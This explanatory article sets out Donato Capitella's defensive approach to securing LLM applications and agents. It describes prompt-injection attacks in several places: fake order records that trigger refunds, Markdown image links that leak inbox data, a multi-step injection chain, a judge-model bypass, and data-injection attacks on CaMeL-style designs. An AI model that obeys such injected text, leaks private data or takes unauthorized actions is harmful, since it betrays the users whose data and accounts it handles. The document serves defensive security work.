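# Donato Capitella's design-level approach to securing LLM applications

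## Why Capitella treats the model's output as untrusted

Donato Capitella is a software engineer and penetration tester, someone companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A speaker biography from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists Capitella as principal security consultant at Reversec, with over 15 years in offensive security and software engineering. Capitella previously held the same title at WithSecure and began testing software that uses language models there in 2023, when clients started asking about it. Capitella had already been building neural networks out of curiosity about how ChatGPT worked, according to *Threat modeling LLM apps*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Practical AI. That curiosity also led to LLM Chronicles, a YouTube series of whiteboard animations and coding labs. Capitella leads the development of spikee, an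 open-source tool for testing such software against attack, and demonstrated it in *Spikee* on a webmail feature that summarizes emails.

Capitella says a program should treat a language model's output like data from a stranger. "We don't trust anything the LLM produces," Capitella told the podcast. One reason is that models make things up. The larger reason is a kind of attack that nobody yet knows how to prevent inside the model, so Capitella wants the surrounding software designed to limit what a hijacked model can do.

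### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output, such as a support chatbot or an email assistant. In an agent, the output also determines which actions the software takes. The software takes these actions through tools, which are functions such as reading a calendar or sending an email.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its training or its intended use. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. In *Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?*, a talk at the DeepSec conference, Capitella (2024) illustrated prompt injection with a harmless example from the programmer Simon Willison. An application asks a model to translate a user's text into French and return the result in a fixed format. The user's text asks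 the model to skip the French and rewrite a sentence in the voice of an 18th-century pirate. The model returns pirate English in the field for the French translation, so the rest of the program detects no error.

This injection is direct because the user typed the rogue request. An indirect injection arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads for a user, such as a job application that a recruiter's software passes to a model. The user is then usually the victim. Capitella's team demonstrated this on Google's Gemini in 2024 by making the assistant answer the user's question and then invite them to click a link to upgrade to a newer version. A user who followed the link gave away private information from their email.

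A model's output is more dangerous in an agent because it turns into actions. WithSecure's *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* describes a chatbot that Capitella built on GPT-4 for an imaginary bookshop. The chatbot could look up orders and refund those that had missed a two-week delivery deadline. Capitella typed in false order dates, disguised as records the agent had already fetched from the shop's system. The agent accepted them and refunded orders that did not qualify.

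### The argument

Capitella's reasoning, spread over the talk and the interview, comes to this:

- A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of natural language.
- Safety training covers only part of the inputs a model can receive.
- Attackers can search the rest for inputs on which the model misbehaves.
- So filters and further training lower the risk without removing it, and the application has to check the output itself.

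The single-stream problem is easiest to see by comparison with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program pastes a visitor's surname into a database command, and if the surname contains command syntax, the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterized queries, also called prepared statements. The program first sends the command with a blank for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the surname separately, so it can only fill the blank. Capitella told Practical AI that the advice for SQL injection is simply to use prepared statements, which eliminate the problem.

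A language model has no equivalent of this. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of an incoming email all enter as one sequence, and no parser determines in advance which parts count as instructions. Developers mark the parts with special tags and train models to respect them, but a tag is only one more cue. Willison discusses a 2026 paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that measured how weak this cue can be. They attacked models with text that imitated the style of a model's own internal reasoning. When they reworded the attacks to change the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests the models were relying heavily on style when they should have relied on the tags. One of their examples is gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems.

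Capitella uses arithmetic to illustrate how few of the possible token sequences training can cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a context of 100,000 tokens (the most text the model can hold at once), there are 50,000^100,000 possible sequences, or about 10^469,897. A Rubik's cube, by comparison, has about 4 × 10^19 arrangements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, covers a tiny fraction of these sequences. Even a trillion training examples would cover only about one part in 10^469,885.

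The sum is right, but it proves less than it seems to. Ordinary language training also covers only a tiny share of possible texts, yet models write grammatical replies to sentences nobody has written before. Behaviour therefore does not always collapse outside the training examples. Training generalizes when the model learns a regularity that holds beyond those examples. Finding out whether "do not take orders from an email" is such a regularity requires experiments, because counting sequences cannot show it.

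Capitella's argument rests on the attacker's ability to search for inputs that make a model fail. If a model goes wrong on one text in a billion billion, ordinary users would never run into that text, but an attacker can search for it by starting from something that nearly worked, changing it, looking at the response and trying again. Capitella points to languages that safety training barely covered, and to the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but Pliny broke it, by Capitella's admittedly loose recollection, within ten minutes of release.

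The defensible conclusion is that nobody can show the failures are gone, and someone is looking for them. Capitella has not softened this conclusion since. In *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* (2026), he holds that prompt-based guardrails, the filters around a model, tend to fail against determined attackers.

### What the 2026 figures show

AI companies now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and the rates have dropped steeply. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Mythos Preview model; and a reading of the Claude Fable 5 card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan, in the second row, is an outside testing company.

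| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
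| Browser use, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% | Digital Applied |

There is also direct evidence that training against attacks generalizes to new ones, which weakens the argument from the size of the input space. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it built because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra also included attackers that were not used in training, some of them quite different from those that were, and Astra still did better than earlier models.

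It is less damaging to the argument from search, because an attacker needs only one success. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker even odds of getting through in about 330 tries. Some figures for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Independent attempts would have passed 99% by the 25th. Attacks evidently succeed early in some scenarios and take many more attempts in others, so repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if they were independent.

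The same model scored 0% in a constrained coding environment, also over 200 attempts. Willison recounts that Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it, and some 6,000 attempts all failed. The attackers differed in skill, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated one might still succeed. Still, the attack success rate against a single model ranged from zero to nearly four in five depending on where it was deployed, which is a good reason to assess the application and not the model alone.

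Capitella made two claims in 2024 that these numbers can test. One was that bigger and more capable models typically offer more attack surface, meaning more ways in. Results fit this claim at first. Opus 4.6 did worse than its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6, at 17.8% against 12.0% in computer use and 80.41% against 55.41% in the browser. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives indirect success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, listed from most to least capable. Astra then broke the pattern, as it was both the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released and the most resistant. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that Astra's companion GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, a failure rate almost fourteen times Astra's. How a lab trains a model now seems to matter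 more than how capable the model is.

The other claim was that aligning a model with current technology would require a method that covers almost the entire input space. Capitella disliked this conclusion and asked for someone to come on the podcast and prove it wrong. The claim still holds for guarantees, but it is wrong about success rates, since the labs cut the attack success rate in the browser from 80% to below 1% without near-complete coverage.

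The reliability of the new rates depends on who carried out the attacks. Testing with a fixed list of old attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker studies the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison drew attention to in 2025, makes this point. The strongest recent result for the defenders comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test its coding agent, Claude Code. Across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current models in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run. Weeks later the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that worked about 80% of the time. It led the agent to unpack an archive and run code that silently loaded a hostile file. Willison later added a correction that the model had not followed any planted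 instruction, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. The distinction matters little for Capitella's purposes, because the agent still proposed a harmful action, and a program that trusted its output would have carried it out.

OpenAI does not rely only on the model's resistance to injection. In June 2026 it released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests ChatGPT can make, so that it is harder to use an injection to send data out. The company says the mode does not stop injections from reaching the model.

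### The 2024 prediction

Capitella also told Practical AI that in one or two years people would no longer much care whether someone could get a chatbot to explain how to cook methamphetamine or build a bomb at home. It would still matter whether an attacker could turn an application against a victim, for instance by stealing the data in its context. Capitella knew this view was unpopular.

Two years on, the leading labs care a great deal about dangerous instructions, though their worry has shifted to biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained in June that the safeguards sent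 users to an older model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

OpenAI lets outsiders test the same kind of protection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that had its external biological filters switched off and rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

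Capitella was wrong about this half of the prediction, at least about the worst cases. But that problem falls mostly to the companies that train the models. The other half is more relevant to a firm that adds a model to its webmail, and it has held up well. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email product Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile message in the inbox caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's Google Form. The leak also depended on a mistake in ordinary software. A security rule allowed the application to load images from a Google address, and forms at that address store any data included in an image request.

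## Threat modelling and the checks around the model

Capitella told Practical AI that it is "pretty meaningless" to ask whether a language model in isolation is secure, much like asking whether a knife can hurt someone. Any knife that cuts well can, so cooks learn a technique for cutting vegetables safely. Developers likewise need a safe way to use a model for a particular job.

What matters is how an attacker could abuse the application around the model. Answering that takes a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, what they control, what they want and who would be harmed. Capitella uses an assistant that summarizes email as an example, and for that assistant the questions come out roughly like this:

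- What data does the model receive? It gets the user's inbox, which may hold contracts, medical letters and password reset links.
- What does the attacker control? Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email and so write part of the model's input.
- Who is the victim? It is the user, who only asked for a summary.
- What can the output set in motion? If the application shows plain text, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it displays web content or can send email, the output can do much more.

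Asking what data the model can access establishes the most an attacker could steal, because the attacker can extract only what the application gives the model. For an agent, that includes everything its tools can fetch, which is usually far more than the initial prompt contains.

The same weakness can be trivial in one product and serious in another, depending on the answers. In *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Capitella says that chatbots with no confidential data and no control over anything have usually been low risk in client tests. Only the attacker who tricks such a chatbot sees the result. The company may still face an embarrassing screenshot, legal trouble over the chatbot's advice, or a large bill, since model providers charge by the token. The risk rises when private data enters the context, and rises further when the model can take actions.

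Many of the checks that follow from these questions are old. Capitella complains that developers who use a model tend to assume every security check needs another model. Companies have been checking email for decades, so the assistant can check the sender's domain before the text reaches the model. An application that reads web pages can look up the site's reputation. An attacker can't get past these checks by changing the wording, because the checks ignore it. A domain check won't stop an email from a colleague's hijacked account, though, so it can only be one layer of defence.

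### The canvas

WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas* is a one-page diagram of controls to put around a model. Capitella's team drew it up because clients had to get an application into production, and a list of risks did not tell them how. Version 2.3 has four rules:

1. Treat the model as untrusted.
2. Validate its outputs.
3. Validate its inputs.
4. Implement adaptive content moderation and suspend offenders.

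Version 2.0 of WithSecure's canvas listed only the first rule. Version 2.1, which Capitella showed at DeepSec in November 2024, had three rules and also added rate limits and sandboxing (running a tool in a closed-off environment). Version 2.3 added the rule on suspensions, the only one aimed at the person behind the text.

Output checks begin with the format. If the application expects a structured reply, such as a set of named fields, the program should reject any field or value it does not recognize. It should block links, scripts and images that are not on an approved list. Before showing the text in a web page, it should convert characters that a browser might treat as code. A Content Security Policy, which limits the addresses a browser may load page content from, adds a second barrier. The remaining checks are for hateful or violent content, invented facts and off-topic replies.

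Some input checks are mundane. A program can limit message length, which saves money even when nobody is attacking. It can also check that messages to an English-language service are in English, which blocks attacks written in less common languages. Topical filters reject questions outside the application's purpose, such as political questions put to a financial assistant, and other filters screen for known injection patterns.

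A third group of controls, called spotlighting, is meant to help the model tell instructions from data. Developers put border strings around a document, mark its text throughout, or present it in a separate turn of the conversation. Capitella's published results for spikee suggest that this is easy to get wrong. The tests covered 19 models, using attack patterns from late 2024. With a bare prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 4% to 90% and averaged 51%. Adding markers around the document made 15 of the 19 models more vulnerable and raised the average to 56%. Adding both the markers and a system message (the developer's standing instructions) lowered the rate for 15 models and brought the average down to 39%. Markers may help only when the model is told what they mean, but the results do not establish this. The models are all old now, and current ones may respond differently.

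Where the model can use tools, the canvas adds limits on permissions and human approval of sensitive actions. It also includes downstream checks, in which the system that receives a request verifies it independently. In Capitella's bookshop experiment, a refund function that looked up the delivery date would have rejected the false claims regardless of the model's output. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, which slows down an attacker's search and limits the bill but does not detect attacks.

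### Why Capitella starts from the output

Capitella works through the canvas backwards, because a hijacked model does no harm until the application shows its output or acts on it. The standard example is an image link. Many chat applications let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation that the application turns into web content. Markdown can include an image by giving its address, and a web address can carry extra data at the end. The attack then runs as follows:

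1. An injected instruction gets the model to write an image link to the attacker's server, with private data from the context encoded in the address.
2. The application displays the reply as web content.
3. The user's browser tries to load the image and sends the full address, data included, to the attacker.

The user does not have to click on anything. Capitella tried this on the demonstration webmail, with a password reset email in the inbox. Of 60 hostile emails, 19 (32%) got the link into the summary. The wording mattered a great deal, with seven of the 15 attack styles failing every time and one succeeding on both tries.

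A rule that blocks images from unapproved addresses would have stopped all 19. The best argument for starting at the output is that a programmer can list the few ways data can leave through a displayed reply, whereas an injection can be phrased in endless ways. The list of approved addresses has to be right, however. In the Superhuman leak, the data went out through a Google address that the application trusted.

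Output checks are much weaker against persuasion than against image links, which a program can recognize with certainty. Capitella concedes that a reply can still contain a short sentence telling the user to send money somewhere, and no format rule will catch that because recognizing a lie requires judgement.

### Models as judges

Developers often use a second model to make that judgement, an arrangement known as "LLM as a judge". The judge reads a message or a reply and classifies it as safe or unsafe, but the text it reads can also contain instructions for the judge. Capitella stressed on the podcast that such a judge is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

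The canvas nevertheless lists judge models as an option. It also includes exact text matching, checks for text similar in meaning to known attacks, and classifiers such as BERT, a small language model that developers can train to sort text into categories. Capitella generally prefers a classifier where one will do. A classifier only returns a label, so an attacker cannot give it a new task, though they can look for hostile text that it labels as harmless.

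A judge that can be fooled may still be useful. Claude Code's auto mode relies on one, and it did well in the Trajectory Labs tests, although Rehberger later got past it. It would be a mistake to treat the judge as a trusted component, because Capitella's first rule applies to it as much as to the model it checks.

### Does suspending attackers work?

All these filters are probabilistic, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Capitella told Practical AI that a company without monitoring and automatic responses is "really doing nothing", because its filters will stop "80% of the attacks, maybe". The application should count how often each user triggers a check and suspend the account at some threshold. It should also alert the security team, because only the application can detect that one user has set off four input checks within a minute, and the team's network logs would show nothing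 unusual.

The 80% was an offhand guess, but a decent one. Spikee's published results include five guardrail configurations tested on 238 hostile prompts. The configurations detected between 44% and 100% of the prompts, with an average just under 80%. That average is probably too high, though, because the prompts were fixed in advance.

Suppose a filter catches each attempt with probability 0.8 and that attempts are independent. The chance of getting at least one text past it in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8^*n*, or about 89% for ten attempts. If the application suspends the account at the second detection, the attacker has to get through on the first or second try, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

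That is a large improvement, but 36% per account is still poor protection. Suspension is more useful when the model itself resists most attacks. If one in a hundred of the texts that pass the filter succeeds against the model, an attacker who is never suspended would need about 350 messages from one account for an even chance of success. If accounts are suspended at the second detection, the attacker would need about 139 accounts for the same chance.

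So the value of the control depends on how hard it is to open extra accounts. An attacker with five accounts and two tries on each is back to the original ten tries and the 89%. A bank that verifies its customers' identity can make that difficult, while a free chatbot that asks only for an email address mostly cannot. Real attempts are also not independent. Someone who has practised on a copy of the filter may get through on the first try, before there is anything to detect.

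Suspension can also harm honest users. Capitella compares it to locking an account after too many wrong passwords, but a filter, unlike a password check, can be mistaken. In the spikee tests, the five configurations raised false alarms on between one and ten of 30 harmless documents. Even at one in 30, a user who sent 20 ordinary messages would have a 14% chance of triggering at least two alarms. The threshold therefore needs a short time window, like the minute in Capitella's example, and suspensions should be temporary. Capitella also recognises that a burst of alarms may mean the checks are faulty, and says someone should investigate before the users leave.

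The most serious gap is indirect injection. When a hostile email sets off the alarm, suspending the account involved would punish the victim and give attackers an easy way to lock people out of their own assistants. The application can quarantine the message and block the sender instead, but attackers can easily switch to a new address. Rule 4 therefore works well against users who attack an application directly, but is weak against the attacks that worry Capitella most.

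### Testing the whole application

In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Applications had meanwhile become more complicated. In the BSides Luxembourg talk a month earlier, Capitella argued that guardrails cannot be applied to only a single prompt when an application passes text through a long chain of model calls and tools. The design of the guardrails has to reflect how data flows through the application, how the application enforces permissions and which risks matter for the use case.

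Capitella's Workout Planner, a demonstration application, makes four model calls in a row. The first rewrites the user's request, the second decides where to send it, the third builds an exercise plan and the fourth describes the plan in plain language. The plan is supposed to contain only numbers, such as exercise codes and repetitions, which leaves no room for hostile text. But the program did not enforce this format, which was specified only in the prompt. Capitella wrote a single message that got through the first two steps and made the third add an extra text field to the plan. That field contained instructions for the last step, which could write any text and produced an image link containing the user's profile.

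In Capitella's scenario, the application accepts a request through its web address, so an attacker can put the hostile message in a link and trick an ordinary user into opening it. Rejecting any unexpected field in the plan would have broken the chain between the third and fourth steps.

Standard tests tend to miss this kind of flaw. When Capitella sent the planner a common jailbreak, the first model call produced the forbidden content, but the next step could not parse the reply, so the application stopped with an error. A tester who saw only the error would have recorded a failed attack.

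Capitella built spikee to test individual LLM applications. The DeepSec slides describe existing tools as benchmarks for models, with huge sets of prompts and results that were hard to act on. With spikee, a tester writes a small set of attacks for one application and sends them through its normal interface. The tool searches the replies for a fixed marker, such as the address of an image link, so no judge model is needed to decide whether the attack worked. The abstract of 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025) describes the targets as concrete security outcomes, including stolen data and scripts that run in a victim's browser, rather than "unsafe conversations".

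Capitella's tool has since become somewhat more like what it was meant to replace. Version 0.9.4 can test a model alone, a guardrail or a whole application, and it offers judge models alongside the simple markers. Whether a reply is harmful depends on its meaning, which a keyword search cannot capture. The tool can also adapt its attacks to the target's responses and spread them over several turns, which makes it more like a real attacker.

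People still find weaknesses that a prepared list of attacks misses. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those rates are far below most of spikee's from 2024, but the models were newer and the definition of success was stricter, so the gap does not measure progress. Capitella advises using a success rate to compare an application before and after a change, and never treating a low rate as proof that the application is secure.

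## Agent designs that control what untrusted data can do

Checks around the model become harder to write as an agent gains tools, because each tool gives a hijacked model another way to do damage. Capitella therefore recommends restricting the agent itself, an approach that comes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). The paper, by fourteen researchers at companies and universities including Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its environment.

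The paper sets out six patterns that apply this principle. In an article for Reversec Labs on 14 August 2025, Capitella added working code for each pattern and assessed what each pattern guarantees. He also added two controls from experience with chatbots, the rate limits and suspensions that appear on the canvas. The code, ReversecLabs' *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns*, is a set of minimal chat applications for teaching and demonstration.

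### Plan-then-execute

Many agents choose each action after reading the result of the last one, so hostile text in a result can influence the choice. A plan-then-execute agent chooses all its actions first. In Capitella's example, a user asks an assistant to email John a summary of the user's calendar:

1. The model reads only the user's request and writes a plan with two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email. The plan names John as the recipient and leaves the body blank.
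2. The orchestrator, which is ordinary program code and not a model, reads the calendar.
3. The orchestrator gives the calendar entries to the model, which proposes a complete email.
4. The orchestrator compares the proposal with the plan. It accepts any body, but it halts if the model has changed the recipient or called a different tool.

Suppose a stranger has sent the user an invitation with hostile text in its description. The text may hijack the model at step 3, but an attempt to send the calendar to the stranger fails at step 4. The pattern protects the control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not the data flow (the information that passes from one action to another). The stranger can still write the body of the email to John, which arrives from the user's own address, and could use it to ask John to approve a payment or to carry another injection for John's assistant.

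The plan can fix the recipient only because the user named John. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks an assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a vacation. The plan must leave the recipients open because the assistant has to work them out from the user's email and calendar. In another of their examples, the user wants the assistant to reply to an email using information from other recent messages. If an attacker sent that email, the correct recipient is the attacker, and an injection could make the assistant hide extra private data in the reply using invisible characters.

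The protection also depends on how much each approved tool can do. An agent allowed only to search for and move files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

### Dual LLM

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In Capitella's demonstration, an email assistant summarizes a message as follows:

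1. The privileged model asks the orchestrator for a summary.
2. The orchestrator passes the message to the quarantined model.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer under a random variable name, along with a record of its source.
4. The privileged model receives only the variable's name. It can use the name in a later tool call, and the orchestrator then substitutes the text.

Hostile text in the email never reaches the model that chooses the actions. Capitella concludes that an injection in one email cannot take over the agent or access data from other emails. The other emails are protected only if the quarantined model receives one email at a time.

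The attacker can still influence what the variable contains. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of the pattern, a quarantined model finds an email address in a document, and the privileged model sends a message there without seeing the address. An injection that changes the address redirects the message, and the privileged model cannot detect the change.

### Code-then-execute and source tracking

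Code-then-execute replaces the plan with a program, which the model writes before the agent reads any untrusted data. Unlike a simple list of steps, a program can repeat an action for every email in a folder or choose between actions. It can also call a quarantined model to process text.

Capitella points out that such a program might join a confidential calendar invitation to a hostile email and give both to the same model call. The injection in the email could then leak the invitation. To prevent this, Capitella's code keeps a record of where each piece of text came from:

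1. A tool that reads untrusted data labels the text with its source.
2. When the program joins two texts, the result carries both labels.
3. Before each call to the quarantined model, the program counts the untrusted sources.
4. If there is more than one, the program stops with an error.

Functions that don't use a model, such as one that prints text, may still handle mixed sources.

This rule is easy to verify but crude. It blocks harmless requests to compare two contracts or answer one email with facts from another. It also allows a single document that contains both a secret and an injection, such as an email thread in which an attacker has replied to a confidential message. If the developer labels a whole calendar as one source, the rule allows the model to read a stranger's invitation together with the user's private appointments. A rule that covers only model calls would not stop a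 program from sending a secret from one document to an address it found in another. Capitella presents the code as a rudimentary version of a more general system called CaMeL.

### The simpler patterns

In an action selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, and the program receives only that action's name. Capitella considers this design immune to any practical prompt injection, because the model never receives the action's result and the user never sees text from the model. A developer would remove this protection by feeding results back to the model or letting it write free-form arguments.

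In the map-reduce design, a separate model call processes each untrusted document and must return data in a fixed format. A later stage combines the results without access to the documents. Capitella's demonstration screens CVs this way and discards any CV whose output doesn't fit the format. If the format allows free text, an injection can reach the next stage, as it did in the Workout Planner.

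Context minimization protects against hostile text in the user's own request. In Capitella's medication chatbot, one model turns the user's question into section numbers from a leaflet, and a second model summarizes those sections without seeing the question. This protection fails if the leaflet contains hostile text or if the first model can pass free text to the second. Even when it holds, a user can manipulate the first model into leaving out a relevant section, such as the one on when not to take the drug.

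### The values that stay open

In both John's email and the redirected message, the agent performs an approved action with a value that an attacker chose. Hirschberg (2026), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, argues that this is a general limit of the patterns because they determine which tool an agent calls, but none of them constrains the arguments. By Hirschberg's count, the paper's authors concede in eight of its ten case studies that something gets past the most constrained design they assessed. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents.

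The case studies support the general point better than they support the count. In the design Hirschberg cites for an assistant that organizes files, a hostile file can still end up in the wrong place. The paper also offers an action selector for that assistant and calls it "trivially immune", though this version loses most of the flexible search that makes the assistant useful. For a booking assistant, the count relies on ordinary access control, because the paper does not assess the security of its dual LLM version. The claim that no pattern constrains arguments is also too strong, since Capitella's orchestrator halts when the model changes John's address and his action selector accepts no arguments.

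The acknowledged weaknesses also differ greatly in severity. A malicious product review can boost the product it describes, but so can an ordinary glowing review. An attacker who controls the body of an email can do much more harm by writing to the user's colleagues in the user's name.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can exploit open values without giving the agent any instructions. The attack disguises hostile text as data the agent has reason to trust. For example, the body of an email can imitate the formatting that separates messages, so that the model perceives a second email from a trusted colleague. An ordinary parser would treat the imitation as plain text. Capitella's bookshop attack used the same kind of disguise. In both cases the agent continues with its intended task but uses false data,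 so a check on the plan finds nothing wrong.

Choi and colleagues ran 108 of these attacks against agents built on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence, 40.7% with a plan-then-execute design and 25.0% with a dual LLM design. Ordinary injected instructions, taken from an existing benchmark, succeeded only 0.2% of the time even with no added defence. Even allowing for the weakness of fixed tests, these results count against the patterns. The patterns protect best against injected instructions, which recent models already resist much better than older ones did, and protect less against false data.

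### CaMeL and its cost

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines code-then-execute with the dual LLM pattern and extends source tracking to every tool call. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a security policy before a tool runs. For example, a policy can block an email containing private data unless the recipient is authorized to read it (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

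Such a policy is more precise than counting sources. The program can combine two documents if the result goes to someone entitled to read both, but it cannot send a secret to a stranger, even if the secret and the stranger's address came from the same document. The policy is also more precise than restricting what software can connect to. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each call came from.

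Choi and colleagues tested the dual LLM design by running CaMeL with its policies switched off. With the strictest policy tracking on, CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks but completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

Other teams have found similar drops in task completion. Most used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped create CaMeL, adapted AgentDojo to systems of several agents and used no policies. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed.

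| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | – | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | – | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | – |
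| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents, excluding refusals | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | – |

Performance drops partly because the model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it cannot add an action when a result shows that one is needed. Better models seem to lose less. GPT-4.1 lost 40 percentage points, GPT-5.5 lost 13, and Fable 5 lost 7 on the tasks it did not refuse. The trend is uneven, though. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, Fable 5 lost 21 points and GPT-5.5 lost only 5.

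The policies also block some legitimate tasks, a separate problem that better planning may not fix. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The file is untrusted and a payment requires trusted details, so a strict policy forbids the payment the user asked for. The size of this effect is uncertain because Garby and colleagues used only 16 banking tasks, which leaves a margin of about 27 points either way on the 37.5%.

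Switching off the policies can also undo the protection of the control flow. When a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with an option for every tool. The file could then select any of them, and an attack succeeded, because fixing a plan in advance restricts very little when the plan already includes every action.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Source tracking cannot catch this kind of attack, because the user chose to trust the file.

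CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) describes it as significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on accurate labels, and two teams have found places where its code loses them. Garby and colleagues report that inserting an untrusted value into a larger piece of text can make the value count as trusted. Choi and colleagues found that labels disappeared when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool's response. They reported this as a bug, and it helps explain why CaMeL's normal policy setting still let 23.1% of their attacks through.

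Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. A hostile entry in the database passed into the summary. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against the repaired system.

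### Capitella's case for specialized agents

Capitella responds to the limits of these designs by recommending narrower agents. The 2025 article argues that developers can already secure specialized agents by limiting what those agents do, without waiting for a fix inside the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend this, and they advise combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

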